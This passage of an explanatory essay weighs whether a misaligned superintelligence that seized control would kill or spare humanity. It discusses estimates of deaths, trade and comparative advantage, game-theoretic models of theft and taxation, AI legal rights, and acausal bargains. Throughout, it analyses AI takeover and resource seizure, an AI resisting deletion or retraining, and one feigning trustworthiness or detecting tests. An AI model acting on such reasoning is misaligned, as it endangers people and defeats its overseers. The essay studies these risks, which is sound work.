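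3 / (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

of everything within reach, and a month's delay loses about one part in 66 billion. If there are around 20 billion galaxies inside the limit, a year costs three or four of them and a month costs about a third of one.

Christiano then notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year for the whole species. Most societies would pay far more than that even for low priorities, such as protecting the environment, sparing people they mostly don't care about, or showing respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist. When our survival takes up so few resources, he argues, even a tiny preference for or against it will outweigh the small gain from using them. So the important question is whether an AI would care about us even slightly.

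Soares thinks that making an AI care about us even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving alignment completely. Christiano thinks that much confidence is unjustified. In a long exchange under another Soares essay, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he argues that humans, the only intelligent species we know of, devote more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want, and that this kindness evolved without any deliberate effort to produce it. Since training would hardly penalise such a small amount of kindness, he sees no reason to be sure that AI systems would have a million times less than we do.

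Our treatment of animals complicates the optimist's case, though. A contributor to the 2024 online discussion *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* points out that people spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them. Our concern for chickens is real, but our desire to eat them outweighs it. So even if an AI had a trace of concern for us, we would still need to know what that concern would compete with.

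### A small share or a weak preference?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, took Christiano's side in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* in September 2025. One reader replied with an example about fruit. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, you will spend your whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than putting 1 percent of it towards apples, unless you get tired of peaches. An AI that slightly likes humans might similarly always find something better to do with the resources. Even a third of a galaxy, a minute share of the universe, contains tens of billions of stars.

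Greenblatt replied that they meant different things by caring slightly. He would call the apple case a slight preference. He uses "caring slightly" to describe an AI that would give up a billionth or a trillionth of whatever it has to keep people alive, however rich it turned out to be.

Suppose an AI can reach N galaxies and would lose c of them by sparing us. An AI with a weak preference for our survival values it at a fixed v galaxies, and spares us only if v > c. An AI that sets aside a share s of its resources for us can spare us if sN > c. Only the second condition depends on N, so the size of the universe helps us only if the AI sets aside a share for us.

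A fixed value on human lives may have to be surprisingly large to save us. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* on Redwood's site imagined an AI that counts each human it kills as a loss of 1 unit and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. The reader thought the loss of 8 billion units from killing everyone would be enough to make the AI slow down and spare us, but that loss equals only 8 million stars. If a month's delay meant losing a third of a galaxy of 100 billion stars, the AI would wait about twelve minutes. If it valued each person as highly as a star, it would wait about eight days. That might be enough if progress were extremely fast, because Christiano thinks that on MIRI's picture of the future the delay would be hours or days instead of a month.

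Greenblatt argues for the second kind of caring on the grounds that people have it. Even people who try hard to do the most good would mostly refuse to kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, because they care about how they treat beings who already exist as well as what the universe ends up containing. The reader with the peaches agrees that this describes humans, and committees whose members want different things, but thinks it fits poorly with AI systems that learn by trial and error from rewards. Another critic thinks a mind so insensitive to scale would be bad at many other tasks, so a superintelligence would be unlikely to have such motives.

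The second criticism seems too strong, because plenty of very capable people will not kill for any gain, however large. A superintelligence might likewise follow a rule against killing people, or it might only weigh their lives against its other goals, in which case a large enough gain could always outweigh them. Nobody knows which kind of restraint training would produce, and estimates of how many people would die depend heavily on the answer.

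### What else could defeat a small motive

Suppose an AI does set aside a billionth of its resources for us. Greenblatt lists several ways in which we could die anyway.

The AI might be impatient. He sets the threshold at an AI that would count a month's delay as a loss of much more than a millionth of what it values. Someone who discounts the future at 5 percent a year, as an ordinary investor might, counts a month's delay as a loss of about 0.4 percent, or 4,000 times that millionth. An AI with even a small fraction of normal human impatience would therefore see sparing us as more than a trivial loss.

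Greenblatt replies that impatient AIs are also less likely to attempt a takeover, since much of the prize may have lost its value to them by the time they win it, and more likely to accept a deal from humans. This reply works if the AIs are extremely impatient. But if they discount the future by 5 percent a year, the prize would still have about nine-tenths of its value after a two-year takeover.

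The conflicts between AI systems that worry Christiano could also outweigh a small motive to spare humans, because an AI that paused to protect people might lose far more than a billionth of its resources to its rivals. One contributor to the discussion of "slightly nice" AI argues that AIs will build further AIs, and that those best at seizing resources will become more common. Over many generations, this selection would tend to remove traces of concern for humans, because they bring no advantage.

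The same contributor would be moderately surprised if superintelligences never learned to make binding agreements that end such a race. But they might learn too late to save humanity. An AI that wants distant galaxies to contain art can make the art after winning the race, but it can't postpone keeping people alive, except perhaps by scanning their brains and storing the results.

Greenblatt's other worry is that an AI might know it slightly wanted us alive but never act on it, which he thinks is plausible but unlikely. People and organisations are bad at pursuing small aims unrelated to their main work, even when doing so would take little effort. Many of us would gladly pay a penny to save a colony of ants from a building site, but almost nobody has ever arranged it. An AI that was reorganising the planet might be better placed to act on such an aim, since it would already be making decisions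 about the places where people live.

A small motive to spare people also does little to protect them during the takeover itself. An AI that is unsure of winning could lose everything, so it won't accept even a 1 percent greater chance of defeat to protect something it values a billionth as much as winning. Greenblatt expects many takeovers to need little killing, partly because human coups usually kill only a small share of a country's people, and partly because an AI could build power slowly without provoking a response. His critics answer that coup leaders want a population to rule, and an AI might not.

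### Caring about us in a way we would not want

An AI might care slightly about humans without caring about what they want. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling people. He expects such an AI to build an improved imitation of us, which he counts as killing us. He compares it to people who set out to preserve nature but redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffer. The result might be lovely, but it wouldn't be the nature they started with. Another reader of Greenblatt's notes compared the AI to a child who wants a pet but may be content with a plush one, which is cheaper and needs no feeding.

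*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "Not in the way that matters." Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alignment isn't a single scale. An AI could behave kindly 95 percent of the time for many reasons that wouldn't lead it to leave us a pleasant corner of the universe, so behaving that way doesn't make it 95 percent kind.

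Christiano thinks decent treatment is less delicate than this suggests. Suppose humans met a weaker species that could talk to us, and we had no reason to harm it. If we offered help and its members told us they would regard it as murder, most of us would try something else. We wouldn't need a perfect theory of their welfare to do that. Someone still unsure what the species wanted could leave it alone.

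Soares doubts that people really prefer to leave creatures alone. He might pay $5 to satisfy every fish's wishes, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into beings that understood friendship. Another participant in the exchange, who is kinder to chickens than most people are, loathes factory farming and would spend heavily to end it, yet wouldn't mind a future with no chickens. An AI that respects the wishes of people who already exist is much safer for us than one that likes humans as a kind of creature, even if both care only slightly.

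The cheapest way to satisfy a preference may also be one that we would hate. Greenblatt's guesses about cost run roughly as follows.

| What the AI preserves | Rough cost to a patient AI |
|---|---|
| Digital copies of people's brains | Perhaps a trillionth of its resources |
| Living people, moved into shelters while industry ruins the surface | A delay of probably less than a month |
| The Earth as a place to live | A delay of probably less than a year, still under a billionth |

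An AI that wanted to use as few resources as possible would go no further than the first row. Greenblatt counts people as dead if they are copied against their wishes or if their copies are never run. He thinks an AI that cares about people's wishes would use the few extra resources needed to keep their bodies alive. His critics think this is a very specific thing for a slightly kind AI to want. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025) guesses that even after a gradual transition to somewhat nice superintelligences, most biological humans would die out within 10 to 80 years, though some might become digital copies with doubtful consent.

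If faint human-like motives do survive training, some of them could be unpleasant. A participant in the exchange with Christiano asked why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth part of cruelty, or of pleasure in exercising power over others. That participant might prefer a quick death to taking that risk. Christiano accepts that an AI could easily care about us in ways that conflict with what we want. He claims only that complete indifference is unlikely, so we can't predict our fate just from how useful our atoms would be to the AI. His argument gives us reason to be less confident of extinction, but little assurance about how the survivors would live.

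### Greenblatt's estimate

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives numerical estimates based on these considerations. The estimates are all conditional on misaligned AI having taken over, so the overall danger also depends on how likely that is. Greenblatt describes them as low-effort guesses about a very speculative subject, but they show where the disagreement matters.

He puts the chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive at 85 percent. The motive could be its own concern for us, or the prospect that someone else, such as a distant civilisation, would reward it for sparing us. He first gives a 20 percent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, which makes the chance that one exists and suffices

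0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or about 70 percent. He then allows a 30 percent chance that the motive is large, which lowers the risk of failure from 20 to about 15 percent and raises the result to about 72 percent. Some AIs might also not want rapid industrial growth at all. After these adjustments he thinks there is about a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

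To this he adds a 4 percent chance of extinction because the AI actively wants to kill people or do something equally bad to them. He adds another 5 percent for the takeover itself, if expansion doesn't kill everyone. The three risks come to 24 percent, which he rounds to 25. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die on average, many of them during the takeover. Expected deaths are therefore

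0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

or about half of everyone alive.

A simplified version of the estimate makes it easier to see which guesses matter most. Assume that everyone dies if the AI has no motive to spare us, that some people survive if the motive exists but falls short, and that the three risks are independent. If p is the chance of a motive, the chance of extinction is

1 − p × (1 − 0.04) × (1 − 0.05)

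With p at 0.85 this gives 22 percent, close to Greenblatt's own figure. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Extinction, given a takeover |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt's inputs | 22% |
| No AI actively wants to kill us | 19% |
| Extinction risk from the takeover itself is 30%, not 5% | 43% |
| The chance of a motive is 50%, not 85% | 54% |
| A motive falls short half the time, and everyone then dies | 61% |
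| The chance of a motive is 12.5% | 89% |

The total depends mostly on whether the AI has a small motive to spare us and whether that motive is strong enough, which is the dispute about peaches and apples. Hostility towards humans hardly affects the total. The last row uses the middle of the range given by the reader who imagined the AI counting stars. That reader put the chance that the AI would care about us even slightly at no more than 10 to 15 percent, and the chance that it would care about us for its own reasons at only about 1 percent.

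Greenblatt later became a little less optimistic. In the discussion that followed, he gave about a 35 percent chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on us. He gave about a 75 percent chance that outside compensation would be enough, provided that the AI took such deals seriously and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If only the AI's own concern counted, p would be 0.35 and the chance of extinction in the simplified version would be 68 percent. Much of his optimism therefore depends on the separate and stranger argument that someone else would compensate the AI for sparing us.

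### Few deaths, or nearly everyone?

Expected deaths of 50 percent could mean that half of humanity dies, or that there is a 50 percent chance that everyone does. Greenblatt's figure combines extinction with many outcomes in which a large minority dies. John Clark Levin thinks those intermediate outcomes are unlikely, and that a superintelligence would probably kill either relatively few people or almost everyone.

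One of Levin's reasons is that people would fight back. If the oceans were about to boil, humans would resist before they knew whether the machines had built enough shelters. They would either stop the AI before it became too strong or give it a reason to exterminate them. Levin also thinks that societies tend to hold up well until they suddenly fail. Hospitals keep deaths in an epidemic low until they run out of beds, and an army can protect civilians from a massacre until it loses. A superintelligence that had broken our armies, power grids and supply chains would face little further resistance.

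He also compares the problem to aircraft accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Only a narrow range of speeds and angles produces a crash that kills about half the passengers. He argues that, similarly, only a narrow range of abilities and intentions would lead a superintelligence to kill about half of humanity.

The aircraft comparison seems weaker than the other two arguments. Passengers on a plane are all in the same crash, while people live all over the world. Wars, plagues and conquests have often killed a large share of a population and then stopped, usually because the conquerors had what they wanted or the disease ran out of victims. An AI that wanted only to end resistance might stop as well. Levin's argument is strongest for an AI that regards any surviving humans as a threat, or whose industry goes on heating the planet after the fighting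 ends.

Levin puts the chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1 percent of people at 63 percent, the chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent at 8 percent, and the chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant in zoo-like captivity at 29 percent. Unlike Greenblatt's figures, these include futures in which no takeover happens. If there is a takeover, Levin expects about 89 percent of people to die. Their estimates also differ partly because they assume different motives. Greenblatt mostly imagines an AI that compares what it would lose by sparing us with what it could gain from distant galaxies, while Levin notes that when today's systems defy people they often seem confused or deliberately malicious. An AI in that state might kill us even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests, so a calculation showing that keeping us alive takes few resources would not stop it.

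## Would it gain more from dealing with us than from destroying us?

A superintelligence that didn't care about people might still keep them alive if it could get something from them. Strangers trade every day without caring much about each other. The economic principle of comparative advantage seems to strengthen this hope, because it shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything.

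### Hotdogs, buns and prime numbers

In his MIRI essay on the sun, Yudkowsky explains comparative advantage with two imaginary countries. Freedonia takes 6 hours of labour to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia makes | Sylvania makes |
|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, in 26 hours | 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, in 50 hours |
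| With trade | 15 hotdogs and 60 buns, in 25 hours | 45 hotdogs and no buns, in 45 hours |

Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, and both end up with what they wanted. The trade saves Freedonia an hour and Sylvania five, even though Freedonia is faster at making both foods.

Trade helps because the two countries give up different amounts to make a hotdog. Freedonia gives up 2.25 buns for each hotdog it makes, while Sylvania gives up 1.5. Any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog leaves both countries better off.

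Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, apply the same reasoning to an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. It is better than people at all the work involved, including maintaining its own computers. But any computing power it uses to steer a repair robot is unavailable for finding primes. It might do better to hire people to maintain the computers and pay them with something it can produce easily, such as the formula for a vaccine.

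### Why this did not save the horses

Sylvania gains from trade compared with being left alone. If Freedonia offered a bad price, Sylvania could refuse and make its own lunch. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, an online post, explains that both sides are guaranteed to benefit because they are free to refuse. In its example, a dictator of England conquers Portugal and puts everyone there to work. He would still want to divide the work efficiently between the two countries, but the Portuguese would benefit only if he wanted them to, because their alternative to obeying him would be death.

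A superintelligence that could overpower us could also seize what we own instead of trading for it. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. But if the AI took the 10,000 joules the person would have spent on the video, it could make 500 videos.

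Seizing the energy is worth a thousand times as much to the AI as the trade. If it would lose only the trade by failing, it would have reason to try whenever its chance of success was better than one in a thousand. People are safer if the AI would lose much more by failing, or if fighting would destroy most of what it hoped to take. Countries seldom gain by invading their trading partners, partly because war destroys people and buildings, which make up much of a country's value. An AI that still depended on human industry would face the same problem.

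The hotdog example also assumes that the Sylvanians will survive whatever happens. Yudkowsky's counterexample is the horse after cars arrived. There was always some job at which a horse was least inferior to an engine, but that job didn't always pay for its hay. The United States had around 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. The post on horses objects that horses never traded with anyone, because they couldn't refuse. That is true, but it makes them a better comparison for people facing a superintelligence, which wouldn't need our consent either.

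A purely self-interested AI in secure control would therefore keep a person alive only if

value of the person's work > value of the resources that keep the person alive

Comparative advantage gives us some reason to think a superintelligence would gain something from dealing with us, but no reason to think it would gain more than it would from destroying us. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. Solar panels on that much land might supply 30 kilowatts on average, enough to run about twenty advanced AI chips. To be worth feeding, a person would have to do more for the AI than those chips could.

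Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen but think it depends on which resource is scarcest for the AI. If energy limits what it can do, people compete with it for energy, and it has an incentive to "let humans starve in the dark." If it is short of chips, people don't compete with it, because they don't need chips to survive. However intelligent it became, it could then give people food and energy in exchange for work that would otherwise tie up its computers.

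That seems right as long as chips are the bottleneck. But an AI short of chips has a strong reason to build more chip factories, which need land, energy and materials. Even if the shortage protected people for ten years, it might not protect them for a hundred.

### Would we be like ants?

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants* (2023), Grace replies that ants could do plenty of work we'd want to trade for. They could clean the inside of pipes, chase other insects off crops, or carry glue to a crack in a wall. We can't get most of this by force, since force only lets us kill ants and take their crumbs.

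Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, so $5 a day might be an attractive wage. Such a colony could move about 70 grams a day, judging by how fast meat ants strip a carcass. She guesses that this is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria, and cleaning costs about $35 an hour in the United States.

Grace argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or make them understand that we would give them something in return. They may also be unable to remember a promise for five minutes. The trade needn't involve difficult ideas. If we could tell ants that we would put honey in the garden when they left the kitchen, both sides would gain. AI systems can already talk to us, so the communication problem wouldn't apply to them.

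But ants can do things that we can't, and Grace concedes that we may eventually be less useful to AI systems than ants could be to us. We might then have little to offer except getting out of the way. That could still be worth something to an AI that would otherwise have to fight us. The offer is less promising if the AI wants the whole planet, because we would have nowhere to go.

### An AI that wants our zinc

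In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) examines what a superintelligence would do if people produced something it wanted. His AI gives no weight to human welfare. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. Thompson begins with people in a strong position and then takes away their protections.

At first, governments can still punish the AI. It chooses whether to trade for the zinc or steal it, and people then decide whether to punish a theft. Let S be what the AI gains from an unpunished theft, E what it gains from trade, and P what it loses if people punish it. Thompson assumes that

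S > E > −P

People like trade best. If the AI steals the zinc, they can either accept a loss of H or lose C to recover the zinc and punish the AI.

We can solve the game by starting with the last decision, which is whether people punish a theft. They will do so only if C is smaller than H. In that case, the AI expects to end up with −P by stealing and E by trading, so it trades. If punishing the AI would hurt people more than the theft did, they will let it go. The AI knows this and steals, because S is larger than E. So even a government strong enough to punish the AI might put up with many small thefts.

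Next, Thompson makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it rivals of equal strength in neighbouring territories. People can now move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. If the AI steals everything, it gets S once and then only a smaller amount, s, in each later period, because people have left. If it skims off a moderate amount, T, they stay and it can do so every period. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much the AI values a gain in the next period compared with the same gain now. Skimming is at least as good as stealing if

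T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

For example, if S is 10, T is 4 and s is 2, the AI skims if δ is at least 0.75, so a patient AI is gentler. But people gain by leaving only if the rival takes less from them. Thompson suggests that a rival might need less zinc or be more benevolent, but if every AI took all it could, moving would not help. The rivals might also fight each other, the danger that worries Christiano most.

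In Thompson's third case, one AI rules everywhere and nobody can leave. If it takes everything, people have little reason or ability to produce more zinc, so its income again falls to s. If it taxes them moderately, they keep working. The same inequality applies, and a patient AI becomes what Thompson calls a "rational autocrat". He expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups of itself.

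He argues that an AI built to care only about the near future, as some safety researchers want, would have less reason to plan a takeover. But if it became powerful anyway, it would also have less reason to leave people anything.

Thompson also considers an AI that enslaves people, and thinks it would provide food, healthcare and even education if these raised their output. History gives limited support for that, because a slave-owner's self-interest protects people only if they are expensive to replace. In the eighteenth century, many sugar planters in the Caribbean worked enslaved people to death because buying new captives was cheaper than keeping people healthy and letting them raise families.

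In the final case, the AI gets only one chance to take zinc, so it has no reason to protect future production. People move first. If they produce a large surplus, the AI steals it. If they produce just enough for themselves, there is almost nothing to steal, and the AI can either ignore them or pay in advance for zinc they haven't made yet. It pays if it values the later delivery enough to prefer this to ignoring them. Thompson takes the idea from a model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

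This bargaining power is weaker than it looks. Thompson's AI can steal, trade or ignore people, but it can't threaten to kill anyone who refuses to work. Refusing to work also protects only zinc that people haven't yet produced, and it doesn't stop the AI from taking the mine and digging the zinc itself.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people can't impose credible punishments, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. He thinks a superintelligence would probably be patient, so he considers this combination less likely than most writers on AI risk do.

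### What if it can make its own zinc?

All of these cases assume that the AI wants what people produce. The middle two also assume that it would earn less after stealing everything than by leaving people enough to keep working (in the model, s is smaller than T). This second assumption is reasonable if the mines stop when people leave or starve, but a superintelligence might seize the mines and run them with robots.

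Suppose the robots produce 6 units of zinc per period for the AI, while taxing people would bring in 4. With S still at 10, the patience the AI needs in order to choose taxation is

(10 − 4) / (10 − 6) = 1.5

But δ can't be greater than 1, so no amount of patience makes taxation worthwhile. A patient AI might even be more dangerous, because it would be more willing to spend years building the robots. The worst outcome could then happen without Thompson's third condition being met.

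Thompson answers in a footnote that even an AI better than people at making zinc might leave the job to them, because it could use its computing power for something more valuable, such as interstellar engineering. This is again an argument from comparative advantage, which explains why the AI might hire people if they were going to be there anyway, but not why it would leave them the land, energy and materials they need.

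He also discusses a self-sufficient AI that wants nothing people have but harms them through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to pollute less, and that the greater the harm, the harder they would try to find a way to do so. But if the AI wants nothing they have, they have nothing to pay it with. The model is most useful for a period when AI systems are powerful but still rely on human industry.

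### Giving AI systems rights

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, focus on that period too. They consider AI systems of very roughly human ability, for which a war with us would be risky, and set aside systems strong enough to reliably overpower humanity. They argue that present law makes such a war more likely. An AI system is property, so the company that owns it can delete or retrain it if the company dislikes its goals, and the authorities will back the company. This gives the system a reason to resist, which gives people a further reason to shut it down.

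They represent this as a game in which each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. The numbers are illustrative.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI gets 5,000, people get 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI gets 0, people get 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If people attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. People face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000, although peace would have given each 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

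Threatening to punish the AI would not help much, since it already expects people to delete or retrain it. A treaty would not help much either, because no court would be left to enforce it if one side destroyed the other. A legal right not to be deleted is also weak protection, because a company could keep an old system but give nearly all its computers to a replacement.

Salib and Goldstein propose instead to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations can. An AI could then sell a vaccine design for computing time and sue the buyer if they didn't provide it. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce. In their example, each side gains 3 from every deal, so after 1,667 deals each has gained more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack.

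They ignore discounting in this calculation, and say that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed. But if each side values the next deal at δ times the present one, an endless series of deals is worth

3 / (1 − δ)

This is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of deals is enough. If the two sides made one deal a day, an AI could discount the future by about 20 percent a year and still prefer peace. With one deal a year, it would have to discount the future by less than a tenth of one percent a year. So the proposal works only if trade is frequent and is worth enough compared with what an attacker could seize.

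Trade also doesn't remove the danger that both sides go to war out of fear. If the AI expects people to attack, it still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting for the next deal. Trade makes peace the best outcome for both, but each side has reason to choose it only if it trusts the other to do the same.

Salib and Goldstein cite encouraging evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These studies are good evidence that trade can make people less willing to fight. They are weaker evidence about an AI, because neither side in these conflicts could easily replace everything the other did.

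Property rights could also make AI systems rich, and wealth might help them become strong enough not to need us. So giving them rights might protect us while they are roughly our equals but protect us less once they are far more powerful.

### An AI afraid of its own helpers

Gans (2017), an economist, argues in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* that an AI might avoid becoming that strong. He imagines a paperclip-making AI that starts with no power to take anything from anyone. To gain that power, it would have to switch on a second AI that specialised in gaining power. But the second AI would have different goals and would soon be stronger, so it could take the paperclip maker's resources. The paperclip maker would be intelligent enough to see that it faced the same problem people face with superintelligence.

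Gans proves that, under his assumptions, the paperclip maker never switches on a power-seeking helper. It does switch on research AIs, which can't take its resources and have the same reason not to create a power-seeker. All these systems would have to get resources through voluntary trade, so people would be no worse off.

Gans's proof assumes that an AI can improve itself only by using other AIs with specialised goals, and that it can become more powerful only with the help of one that specialises in power. Gans acknowledges that the danger would return if an AI could improve itself as a single system and keep its original goals, but he doesn't try to settle whether it could.

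A superintelligence might also avoid the problem by running many copies of itself, since copies that all wanted the same paperclips would have less reason to turn on each other. Thompson simply assumes that it would be strong enough to control its helpers. People are already building AI systems that they aren't sure they can control, partly because they fear that someone else will do it first, and an AI with rivals might take the same risk.

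In a later blog post, *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*, Gans draws a more modest conclusion. A superintelligence might stop improving itself, or might first look for a way to control its upgrades, which would slow it down and give us time. This seems more plausible than the idea that it would never seek power. He adds that an AI unsure which of the Earth's resources it would need later would have a reason not to wreck the planet. But he admits that this might lead it to control people instead of leaving them free.

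### Could somebody else pay for us?

Even if people had nothing to offer, a superintelligence might spare them because somebody else would reward it for doing so. Greenblatt's estimates depend heavily on this possibility. The three main versions differ in who would give the reward and how.

In the most ordinary version of this argument, the AI keeps humans to trade with aliens. As it spreads through space, it might meet aliens who care about humans and who could offer it materials or territory in exchange for living people or scans of human brains. An AI that thought this was possible might keep some people, or their scans, to sell later. Soares accepts that it might, and that kind aliens might then give us somewhere to live. But he points out that this means dying and relying on the compassion of strangers. The aliens might also have lost control of their own AI, and then there might be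 no kind aliens left to trade with.

A stranger version involves civilisations that the AI will never meet, because they are in another universe or too far away for any signal to arrive. Philosophers call this acausal trade, because neither side can cause anything to happen where the other is. Suppose a distant civilisation has kept control of its own AI and wants other species to survive. It works out what kinds of AI are likely to exist elsewhere, and predicts that some of them want paperclips. It decides to make some paperclips itself, but only if it predicts that such AIs would spare their creators in return. A paperclip-making AI on Earth works out that civilisations like this probably exist, and spares us because it expects that AIs that spare their creators get more paperclips made elsewhere.

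An AI that considered only the effects its actions cause would see no benefit in sparing us as part of such a bargain, since nothing it did could affect a place beyond its reach. But some decision theorists think an agent should also take into account that others have correctly predicted its choice. An AI that reasoned this way might take part, but only if the distant civilisation could predict well enough to tell an AI that would spare people from one that would not. If the civilisation would reward the AI in either case, the AI would have no reason to spare us.

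For the same reason, Soares doubts that we could make such a bargain ourselves by agreeing to release an AI in return for a share of the universe. We would have to understand its mind well enough to know whether it would keep the promise once it was free. An AI that planned to cheat would try to look exactly like one that would keep its word. He argues that anyone who understood AI minds that well could probably build a friendly one instead.

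His main objection to relying on distant friends is that they could spend their resources on many things other than us, such as giant gold obelisks or better lives for their own people. To trade with a paperclip maker, they would also have to fill part of their own territory with paperclips, when they could do more good by using it for people directly.

This objection is strongest against the hope of getting a large share of the universe. Just keeping us alive might take very few resources. Suppose that for every civilisation that keeps control of its AI, 99 others lose control, and that each of those 99 AIs wants a billionth of a universe's resources in return for sparing its creators. The civilisation that kept control could meet all 99 demands with about a ten-millionth of its resources. Such civilisations might include people very like us, who would care more about our fate than about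 obelisks. But they would still have to guess what each AI wanted and predict whether it would keep the bargain, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

In the third version, the AI might suspect that it is in a simulation built to test how it treats weaker beings, and that good behaviour will be rewarded outside the simulation. If sparing us would take a billionth of its resources, and it thought that passing the test would double them, even a one-in-a-billion chance of being tested would make the expected gain equal the loss.

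Soares answers that an imagined tester might just as easily reward the AI for making corkscrews, or for pursuing its own goals ruthlessly. He also thinks a superintelligence could tell when it had reached the real world, because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation people could run. That is a good reason to doubt that we could fool an AI with our own tests, but it doesn't rule out testers with much larger computers. Testers may also be more likely to check for kindness than for corkscrew-making, since anyone about to release a powerful AI would want to know how it treats its creators. Still, these probabilities are so small that a slight change in the AI's guesses about who might be testing it could reverse its decision.

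Even if one of these offers persuaded the AI to spare us, it would have no reason to do more for us than the buyer wanted and could check. A buyer who cared about our freedom might insist on it, but one who only wanted a record of our species might accept brain scans.

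## Would a more intelligent mind be kinder, or could it be made so?

Trade and rewards protect people only while a superintelligence gains from them. One that cared about people would not need a reward to spare us. Some people expect intelligence to make it care, since a mind that understood everything else would also understand that killing us is wrong. Others doubt that kindness comes automatically, but think developers can build it in or AI systems will pick it up from human writing.

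### Would it discover that killing us is wrong?

*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* describes the first of these hopes as the view that AI will be "benevolent by default". The most careful argument for it starts from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, much as claims in arithmetic are. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung (2024) credits a three-step version of this argument to the mathematician Olle Häggström.

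1. There are moral truths, and minds can discover them.
2. A superintelligence would discover them, since it is better than we are at discovering things.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it.

If all three steps are right, a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. Even Bostrom, who named the orthogonality thesis, allows for something like the second step. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) quotes him as writing that people understand right and wrong imperfectly and that a superintelligence "could understand these things better".

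The third step, which philosophers call moral internalism, is that anyone who knows what is right will care, at least somewhat, about doing it. If this is false, a superintelligence might know ethics in detail without feeling bound by it, the way a historian knows the rules of a dead religion.

In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 percent of the philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both. The real share is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

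Dung grants internalism for the sake of argument and still thinks the conclusion doesn't follow. Internalism is a claim about which judgements count as moral judgements, so it doesn't predict how knowledge will change anyone. Similarly, vegetarians by definition don't eat meat, but that definition doesn't prevent anyone from eating it. Philosophers also discuss amoralists, people who can give excellent ethical advice but feel no pull to follow it. Strict internalists answer that amoralists don't sincerely judge that they ought to act, and perhaps use "ought" only to report what other people call right. They could also deny that a superintelligence had made a real moral judgement if it announced that killing is wrong and then turned us into paperclips, but it would still have killed us.

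Many internalists hold weaker views. Some say moral judgments are sure to motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and some say other motives can outweigh the moral one. A superintelligence might not be psychologically normal, and a strong desire for paperclips might outweigh a weak moral motive.

*Against Coercion* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It argues that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will follow the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But a genuine moral agent presumably acts on its moral judgements, so the argument assumes that an AI that knows what is right will also care about it, which Dung disputes.

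### Would it question its own goals?

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that since people can ask whether their goals are sensible, a superintelligence could too, and it would presumably notice that filling the universe with paperclips is pointless. Dung replies that being able to change a goal doesn't give a system a motive to do so. Like Omohundro's chess robot, a system whose only goal is to make paperclips has a reason to keep that goal. This is the main defence of the orthogonality thesis. Reasoning can show a system how to achieve its goals, but the system will adopt a new final goal only if one of its existing goals gives it a reason to.

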